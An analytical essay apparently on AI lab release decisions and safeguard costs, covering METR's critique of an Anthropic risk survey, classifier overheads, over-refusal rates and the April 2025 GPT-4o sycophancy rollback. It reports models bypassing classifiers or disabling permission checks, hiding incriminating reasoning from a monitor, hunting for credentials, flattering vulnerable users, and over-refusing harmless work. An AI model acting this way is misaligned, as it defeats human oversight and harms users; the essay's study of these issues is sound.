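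METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. In the delay example above, the best decision changed at 4.8%, so an answer covering everything from 0 to 50% would not have helped.

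Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up by direct message and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of those conversations. METR noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It also noted that Anthropic had questioned only those whose answers implied more risk. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether stricter protections applied.

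One of the five participants never directly said that the model was below the threshold, yet Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model had reached it. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no", and Anthropic was expected to correct the text. METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, because research could speed up dangerously without full automation if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

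METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field. Anthropic released the model in February and METR's official review began on 6 March, so neither the review nor the months of public use could have informed the launch.

METR suggested some easy fixes: asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and offering an answer such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage. It also suggested tracking other signs of faster AI progress, such as research spending. By August, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic had written more detailed definitions of its risk thresholds. These should leave less room for employees to interpret the same question differently, but if the definitions keep changing, successive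 reports will be hard to compare.

### How rivals shorten testing

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. A member of the testing team told the paper a week had been enough, and a spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful.

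In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for testing that had once taken months. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, and one participant said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is partly convincing, because a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But automation helps least with the slow, unplanned exploration through which human testers are likely to find an ability that no existing test covers.

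Competition can also reorder a roadmap. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, as The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. The episode shows how quickly a chief executive can change everyone's priorities, including those of the safety staff who have to review whatever the product teams build next. It is not evidence that OpenAI cut safety work, because the postponed projects were all commercial.

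### Clauses about competitors

Some labs account for rivals' conduct in their safety frameworks. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind presented the recommended protections in its 2025 framework as advice for the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones.

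The argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company adds little risk by offering the same help. This is sometimes true, but a second unprotected model gives criminals another option if the first company fixes its model. Companies may also underestimate a rival's protections because they can't see most of them. If each lab lowers its standards to just above what it believes the other is doing, both can end up far below where they started. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment helps because it lets outsiders at least check whether the company has made one.

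Before 2026, Anthropic had a similar clause that let it lower its required protections if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its 2023 pledge to pause when its protections were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, as does *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

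According to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He said one company's pause wouldn't make the world safer if the rest of the industry continued, and he described the policy change as a renewed commitment to safety. TechTrenches argues that Anthropic removed the only line in the policy that could have prevented a release and replaced it with a promise to document one. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month, but calls the company's defence "substantive".

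Kaplan is probably right that a lone pause would do little good if rivals quickly took Anthropic's customers and caught up with its models. His argument is weaker for a short delay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. So Anthropic can still choose to wait. The old pledge would have mattered most when waiting was expensive and the company didn't want to, which is when it is least likely to delay voluntarily.

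### What a new model is worth

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, shows why delaying releases is expensive. Wang and Soni (2026), who read a draft in September, report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic said new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic also called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain. In the public version, filed on 26 October, it added that more than 80% of revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

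If Anthropic had skipped a release, many customers would have kept paying for the older model, so it would not necessarily have lost 80% of its revenue. But some would have left, and Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that many of the largest customers have no long contract.

The sums are also far larger than those in the delay example. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $1.3 billion a week. If postponing a flagship model cost just 1% of weekly revenue, a four-week delay would cost about $52 million. Halving the chance of a $500 million harm would then justify the delay only if the yearly chance were above roughly 20%. A company of this size can cause much more than $500 million of harm, but its finance staff can estimate the lost sales far more precisely than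 its safety staff can estimate the harm.

Rushing a release can also be expensive. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover a dangerous ability only after launching a model and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings aren't evidence that Anthropic has skipped a test. The statements about revenue are better evidence of pressure on release dates, though Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors with how well its new models sell.

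Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to Dagens PS, the company said his call applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, for which current safeguards would be inadequate. thezvi replied that Anthropic now had such a clear lead that it could hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic's policy, as Semafor described it, still allows for a pause in roughly that situation. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone.

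Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. In November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman also cited the competitive disadvantage of their company's September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under OpenAI's proposal, every developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before building a model above an agreed level of capability. The first threshold would concern whether the developer could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. If rivals had to meet the same condition, a lab would lose much less by waiting.

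OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits. Until someone enforces them, a lab that waits for its own safeguards can't be sure that its rivals are doing the same.

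## Measuring what a safeguard costs the product

A launch delay happens once, but the false refusals, slower answers and extra compute from a safeguard continue for as long as it is in use. Product and safety staff both need to measure these drawbacks and what the safeguard prevents, and all of the usual measurements can mislead.

### Product and safety measurements

| Measurement | What it misses | How a team could game it |
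|---|---|---|
| User preference | Whether the preferred answer was true or good for the user | Flatter people or write longer answers |
| Return visits | Whether people came back because they were helped or because they had become dependent | Encourage reliance |
| Task completion | Damage done along the way | Leave subjects that trigger safeguards out of the test |
| Speed | Time the user spends fixing a poor answer | Skip checks |
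| Cost | Mistakes that the customer pays for | Send hard requests to a weaker model |
| Harmful-response rate | Harms that nobody wrote a test for | Refuse everything sensitive |
| False refusals | Users who have stopped asking | Test only easy questions, or answer vaguely |
| Interventions per session | Whether each intervention was right | Forbid less |
| Unauthorised actions | Harm from actions the user did allow | Ask permission for everything |

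User preference is a poor guide to a safeguard's value because people can only rate what they see. They don't see the attacks it prevents, so in a preference test, a safeguard against rare misuse can seem only to make the product worse.

Task completion is a more useful measure, because a lab can keep the model fixed and change only the safeguards. Anthropic published such a comparison when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. They are the same model, but Fable is for the general public and Mythos has lighter safeguards for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Fable scored 55.8%. When a cybersecurity task triggered Fable's safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished it. The safeguards therefore seem to have lowered the score by about five points, or roughly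 one in twelve of the tasks the model could otherwise have done. The drop may be smaller for ordinary customers if their work involves less cybersecurity than the test does.

Scores for written answers need a correction for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes HealthBench Professional, which marks medical answers against a list of criteria. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5 wrote 3,818 characters on average and lost 5.4 of its 57.2 points. Astra wrote 3,185 and lost 3.5 of its 68.2. Without this correction, a safety change that shortened answers could look like a drop in quality.

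The rate of unauthorised actions depends on how often the model stops to ask for approval. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests in workplace software, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, caused a bad outcome such as an unapproved purchase in 18.8% of tasks. An instruction telling the model when to get the user's approval cut that to 8.0%. The same instruction made little difference to Astra's overall rate (3.4% without it and 3.0% with it), though it reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. These rates don't measure how often the model interrupts the user, so a model that asked permission before every click could score perfectly even if it were unbearable to use.

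OpenAI also reran 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks in a simulation and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But the monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warns that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, even though its total was lower.

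A rate also depends on the unit being counted. Anthropic found that during internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around classifiers or permission checks, or switched the checks off for its helper agents, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one output from the model, and a long coding session can contain hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the cases were spread evenly, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would include such a case.

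None of these measurements, including the rate of false refusals, count sales lost because of a safeguard, such as when a bank refuses to buy the product because of a data storage rule. Anthropic at first required business customers to let it store their data so that it could watch for misuse. After they objected, it developed a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. It plans to introduce the system in phases.

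### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to sell the product. The researchers then expanded the list of harmless content and reset the thresholds at which the classifiers block a conversation. They first limited how many harmless conversations in public test sets the system could refuse. In one set, the refusal rate could rise by no more than half a percentage point. Among the settings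 that met the limits, they chose the one that caught the most harmful requests.

The improved version, which covered chemical weapons, refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer. It cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts against Claude from 86% to 4.4%.

An increase of 0.38% in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the work, reports that the increase wasn't statistically significant. The sample was too small to measure such a low rate well, so this result doesn't show that there was no increase. Sharma and colleagues also found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions. When they applied the same method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

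A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs:

| Design | Added compute (old design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious gaps found per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Combined: one classifier reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage: a small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
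| Probe: a check of the model's internal activity, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The two-stage design saves money because the small classifier reads everything and passes only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The small classifier can be overcautious because it sends suspicious exchanges for a second look instead of refusing them. But reading everything still accounts for 77% of the design's cost. The probe design replaces the small classifier with a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while it answers, which costs almost nothing. Removing that 77% cuts the cost from 27.8 to 6.4. The probe also passes on only 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the cost further to 3.5.

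Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final compute overhead of about 1%. That fits the 2025 figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of designs, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two-stage design produced fewer refusals than the final one. They also compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but this overstates the improvement because the two figures come from different models, classifiers and samples of traffic. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifier ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have refused. Some of those exchanges may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be lower.

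The safety gain is also less certain than the saving in compute. Paid testers found one serious gap in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, they would have found three or four. This is encouraging, but one finding is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

### Why most flags are wrong

If a classifier looks for something rare, it can be right about almost every conversation and still be wrong most of the times it flags one. A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and mistakenly flags a small share of the harmless ones.

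share of flags that are correct = harmful conversations caught ÷ (harmful conversations caught + false alarms)

| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 950 | about 40,000 | about 2% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 5,000 | about 16% |

The right response to a flag depends on these numbers. If the company closed every flagged account, about 98 out of 100 closures would be mistakes at the higher rate. Switching the user to a weaker model does much less damage when the flag is wrong. Human reviewers could also check the flags, but at five minutes per flag, they would need about 3,400 hours at the higher rate and about 500 at the lower one.

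The share of correct flags is a poor measure of how much harm gets through. Suppose a team changes the second classifier so that it catches only 80% of harmful conversations. The share of correct flags falls from 16% to 14%, which might look like noise on a weekly chart, but the number of missed harmful conversations rises from 50 to 200.

False alarms also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. If all 5,000 came from 100,000 conversations about chemistry, the classifier would interrupt 5% of those conversations. A chemist who used the chatbot once every working day would be interrupted about once a month, while most other users would never be interrupted. If chemists then stopped using the product, a product manager who saw only the 0.05% average would not know why.

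### Fable 5.1 and Astra

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced fewer interruptions for its customers, and OpenAI warned its own customers to expect some.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company launched the original Fable 5 in June with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. The company believed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

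On 7 August Anthropic introduced a narrower filter that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic repeated the 85% figure when it announced Fable 5.1, describing it there as a reduction for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. It also said Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards.

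Customers had complained about the interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions. A routing company benefits when customers use several models, but Anthropic also acknowledged the complaints.

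A percentage cut means little without the starting rate. Puresource News reported that at launch at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a switch to another model. If this second-hand figure is right, up to 5% of sessions were interrupted, which could be 100 times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Sonnet 4.5. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests. Anthropic already knew how to build an accurate classifier in January, so most of the difference probably comes from its decision, by June, to forbid far more.

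OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". They could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In other products, such as the interface that software developers use, the task stops. The same false alarm could therefore delay a ChatGPT user by a few seconds or ruin a developer's overnight job.

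OpenAI runs this monitor whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, at what it calls a "significant compute cost", but it gave no figure in its safety overview. Constantin reported roughly 20% overhead for OpenAI's monitoring. If that figure covers the same system, the monitor adds far more overhead than Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers.

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasted Anthropic's "commercially friendly note" with OpenAI's more sober one. Both companies were preparing to go public and had to reassure investors as well as governments. But their models were also at different stages. Anthropic was relaxing a filter after almost three months of use, while OpenAI was about to release its first Critical model. Anthropic had likewise said in June it was starting conservatively, and OpenAI now planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions over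 time.

### Better targeting or a looser rule

A 60% fall in interventions may mean that the filter is making fewer mistakes or that the company is forbidding less. Anthropic says its cybersecurity figure reflects both, because customers are now allowed to use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. It also describes the change as 60% fewer "false positives", which is imprecise because blocking a search for vulnerabilities was correct under the old rule.

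Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times: 40 times to stop a search for vulnerabilities, 50 times by mistake, and 10 times for requests that both the old and new rules forbid. The new rule allows the vulnerability searches, which removes 40 interventions. If the total falls to 40, better targeting has removed only 20 of the 50 mistakes. The reported improvement would be 60%, but the filter's mistakes would have fallen by 40%.

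A looser rule can still be better. People who defend computer systems need to find flaws before attackers do, and a filter that blocks this work leaves those systems weaker. But attackers look for flaws too, so the decision to allow the work needs its own risk assessment. Managers might skip that assessment if the change is described to them as a technical improvement.

Anthropic says it moved the boundary of its biology filter through a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. It checked that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on dangerous and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't give the rate at which the filter misses such requests, so "generally" could mean 99% or 90%.

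Anthropic could settle the question by running the old and new filters on the same past requests. Experts would label each request under each rule, without knowing which filter had flagged it, and Anthropic could publish the false alarms and the misses separately. Counting interventions per biology or security request, as well as per session, would also help. People who were blocked repeatedly in June may have stopped making those requests, which would lower interventions per session even if the filter hadn't changed.

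Misses are much harder to count than false alarms. In the example with 10 million conversations, the classifier missed 50 harmful ones, or one in 200,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would very likely find none. A lab therefore has to write realistic harmful requests and count how many get through. Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported no evidence of the most severe kind of bypass. That is reassuring about the worst failures but doesn't give the rate of ordinary misses.

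### From refusal to safe completion

A refusal withholds the harmless part of an answer along with the dangerous part. OpenAI has tried to reduce this loss by training its models to give as much help as they safely can, an approach called safe completion. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together may want to prevent an accident or cause one. A refusal leaves the careful person in danger. A safe completion names the products to keep apart and explains what to do after breathing the fumes, but doesn't help anyone produce more of them. OpenAI's graders judge whether the answer and any actions the model took break OpenAI's rules, however suspicious the request looked.

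This approach may let a lab improve safety and usefulness together. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer refusals and fewer needless or judgmental warnings. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one measure got better and none got worse.

OpenAI's tests of harmful requests favor new models, which weakens the evidence. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so they include those models' known failures but not the ones a new model might introduce. OpenAI also measures an answer's safety separately from its helpfulness, which is necessary because an empty answer would be perfectly safe but unhelpful.

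OpenAI ran the safety tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and monitors used in the finished product. Astra can therefore refuse fewer harmless requests in these tests while its users face more interruptions. A product manager who reads only the model's results will underestimate how often customers are interrupted.

Astra's results on two biology tests give a rough idea of what it still withholds. On 108 questions about errors in commonly published laboratory procedures, it scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. On 60 questions about obstacles to making a biological weapon, the scores were 63.3% and 90.0%. The four-point gap on ordinary procedures is probably mostly help that legitimate scientists lose, while the 27-point gap on weapons may be just what OpenAI wanted. Both adjusted scores are upper limits, since Astra might have got some of the refused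 questions wrong.

Safe completion also makes false refusals harder to count. Users can see a refusal and complain about it, but they may not realise that a partial answer leaves something out, or may assume that the model doesn't know. A lab could then report fewer refusals without giving people much more of what they asked for.

### Comparing candidates on two axes

A chart can show which candidate safeguards are worth discussing. The team tests every candidate on the same requests, then plots false refusals along the bottom and harmful responses up the side. The best candidates are near the lower left corner. The team crosses out any candidate that another one beats on both measures.

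For example, Anthropic's four classifier designs can be plotted with refused traffic on the horizontal axis and serious gaps on the vertical axis. The old design is worse than the other three on both measures, which rules it out. The two-stage design beats the combined classifier on both by margins small enough to be chance, but the combined classifier also uses more than five times as much compute as the two-stage design, which rules it out too. Of the remaining two, the probe design had fewer serious gaps than the two-stage design and uses an eighth of the compute, but it refuses about 1,400 more conversations in every 10 million. The chart doesn't show whether the benefits justify the extra refusals.

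Each point represents a classifier at one setting. Raising the threshold for blocking normally moves the point left and up, with fewer false refusals and more missed harm. The points for all the settings form a curve, and better training moves the whole curve towards the bottom-left corner, where both errors are low. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 show how far the point moved left, but they don't include a miss rate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it also moved up.

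The points need margins of error. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for danger and recorded how often each refused to do the task:

| Model | Refused on toxins (95% range) | Refused on harmless sequences (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% (74–88%) | 38% (33–43%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% (64–85%) | 7% (4–9%) |

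If a refusal counts as protection, none of the three models is worse than another on both measures. But most teams could drop Sonnet 5, because it refused harmless sequences almost six times as often as Opus 4.8 and may be no better on toxins, where the two models' ranges overlap heavily.

The team must also decide how to count refusals before drawing the chart. The models in *BioFirewall* had to judge whether a sequence was dangerous, and a model that refuses hasn't identified anything. The share of toxins the models caught differs about tenfold depending on whether refusals count as catches.

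Haiku 4.5 refused nothing, so no other model can have a lower false-refusal rate, and it always stays on the chart. But it let through every sequence except one harmless one. To remove a candidate like this, the team needs to set a maximum acceptable rate of missed harm in advance.

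## Deciding on a launch when the signals conflict

Measurements can rule out the worst candidates, but someone still has to decide whether the best one is good enough to release. The evidence often conflicts at that stage. Users may love a model that an experienced tester distrusts, or a model may finish more tasks while being less honest about how it did them.

### Release, restrict, delay or cancel

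The case for releasing a doubtful model is strongest when the company could notice any harm quickly and undo it. Ordinary use reveals faults that no tester thought of. Waiting can also be bad for safety, because people keep using the old model, which may be worse in most respects.

A company can instead release the model but restrict who may use it or what it may do. This works best when the danger depends on the user's intentions, since the company can limit the riskiest functions to customers it has vetted. It works badly against a fault such as flattering users, which harms honest customers too.

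A delay is most useful when the team knows what it will do with the time. If a tester suspects that the model flatters users and nobody has measured it, a week may be enough to write and run a test. Without a plan like that, the team will probably still disagree when the week is over.

Cancelling a version can be a smaller loss than it seems. If the fault needs retraining and a successor is two months away, engineers who repair the current candidate are working on a model customers will soon abandon. The company has already spent the money on training, so what it loses by cancelling is two months of customer use and the revenue from it.

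A team that has built several candidates can also release a different one. OpenAI probably had that choice in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including a new reward for thumbs-up ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

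According to OpenAI's post-mortem, most of the evidence at the launch review was good. The model did well on the fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited it, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process. Nobody had specifically asked the hands-on testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

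OpenAI considered holding the update back solely because of the testers' doubts. It decided to launch it because the trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd praise, and some of the answers were dangerous. When one user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. "We missed the mark," Altman wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

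### Who overruled the testers, and why

The New York Times reconstructed the decision in November 2025 after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The objection sounds weightier in its account than in OpenAI's, because the doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and not just from a few individual testers. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team was overruled when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back.

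In *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, the blogger varunprajan quotes the newspaper's account at length. Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

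In the post-mortem, "usage patterns" are among the things an A/B test measures, but the only reason given for the decision is "positive signals" from users. Judging by the newspaper's account, one of those signals was whether users returned daily. Users may return only because they depend on the product, whereas a thumbs-up is at least an opinion of an answer.

HH's selection from several candidates also matters. If flattery brings people back, choosing the version with the most return visits will tend to select the most flattering one, even if no engineer wanted that. Another candidate from the shortlist might have been a little less popular and much less sycophantic.

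It is still unclear who made the final decision. OpenAI wrote that "we" decided, and in July 2025 Georgetown Law still listed who authorised the release as an open question. Nick Turley ran ChatGPT and had brought in a measurement company to track how often people used it. That gave him influence over what counted as success, but it doesn't establish that he overruled Model Behavior himself.

The rollback didn't end the wider problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that, since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. OpenAI restored a version from late March, so users may have returned to a milder form of the same behaviour.

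According to The Decoder, the newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. An update that lasted about four days can't account for all of these cases. Micky Small, who believed ChatGPT's promise that a soulmate would meet her at a beach, blames its expanded memory, according to CBS News' *These people turned to ChatGPT for information*. OpenAI has said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

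### How much an uneasy tester should count

Stopping a launch because of a feeling is harder than it looks in hindsight, since a lab that stopped every time someone felt uneasy would release very little. The AI research newsletter Interconnects AI estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. It also pointed out that odd models are common during development and that working out what is wrong with one can be very hard.

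But good results on other tests don't necessarily answer a tester's doubt. What matters is how much more likely each piece of evidence is if the model is harmful than if it is sound:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if harmful ÷ chance of the evidence if sound)

Suppose that one update in ten has a serious problem with flattery, so the odds start at 1 to 9. With invented but plausible figures, and treating each piece of evidence as independent, the probability changes like this:

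| Evidence | Chance if harmful | Chance if sound | Probability that the update is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | | 10% |
| Expert testers are uneasy | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| Users prefer it in the A/B test | 70% | 50% | 38% |
| It does well on tests that don't cover flattery | 90% | 95% | 37% |
| It passes a new test for flattery | 10% | 90% | 6% |

Success in the A/B test raises the probability of harm, because people like flattery. The good test scores hardly change it, because a flattering model can be as good at mathematics as a frank one. A team that counted two good signals against one bad one would have launched with a 37% risk of harm. One relevant test would have been far more informative, lowering the risk to 6% if the model passed and raising it to about 84% if it failed.

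OpenAI could have used existing questions for such a test. Georgetown Law points to public collections designed to reveal sycophancy, including one from Anthropic. Staff could have compared how the old and new versions answered them. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so a week's delay wouldn't have broken a public promise.

Another weakness of A/B tests, which varunprajan describes from a data scientist's point of view, is that averages can improve while a small, vulnerable group gets worse. If a trial includes a million people and 700 of them show signs of psychosis or mania, their reactions will hardly affect the overall approval rate. A company with hundreds of millions of users could examine such groups separately, but someone has to decide to do so.

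Labs can make qualitative objections easier to use. Testers can save the conversations that worried them, say what would change their minds, and record their verdicts before they see the A/B results. Over several launches, a lab could then check whose doubts proved right. The Model Behavior team's warning about HH would count as one correct call, but that isn't enough to show how often the team was wrong.

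### OpenAI's promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch. It said it would block a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

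Three months later, Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had done these things. The company had published only general summaries and had not arranged independent verification.

Later evidence on the promises about testing is more favorable. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. By September 2026 its system card for GPT-6 Astra included separate tests for deception in coding and for how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. Outside researchers who simulated a delusional user found that a newer ChatGPT model and Claude handled the conversation better than Grok and Gemini, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. That result suggests the model improved, but it can't show whether OpenAI now listens to its testers.

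The commercial pressure that had favoured HH also returned quickly. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to New York Times passages quoted by varunprajan. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A product team could pursue that goal harmlessly, such as by making the product faster, but it would also have a reason to favour the next version that brings people back every day, as HH did.

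### What restricting GPT-6 Astra cost

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, with restrictions. The public version could help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

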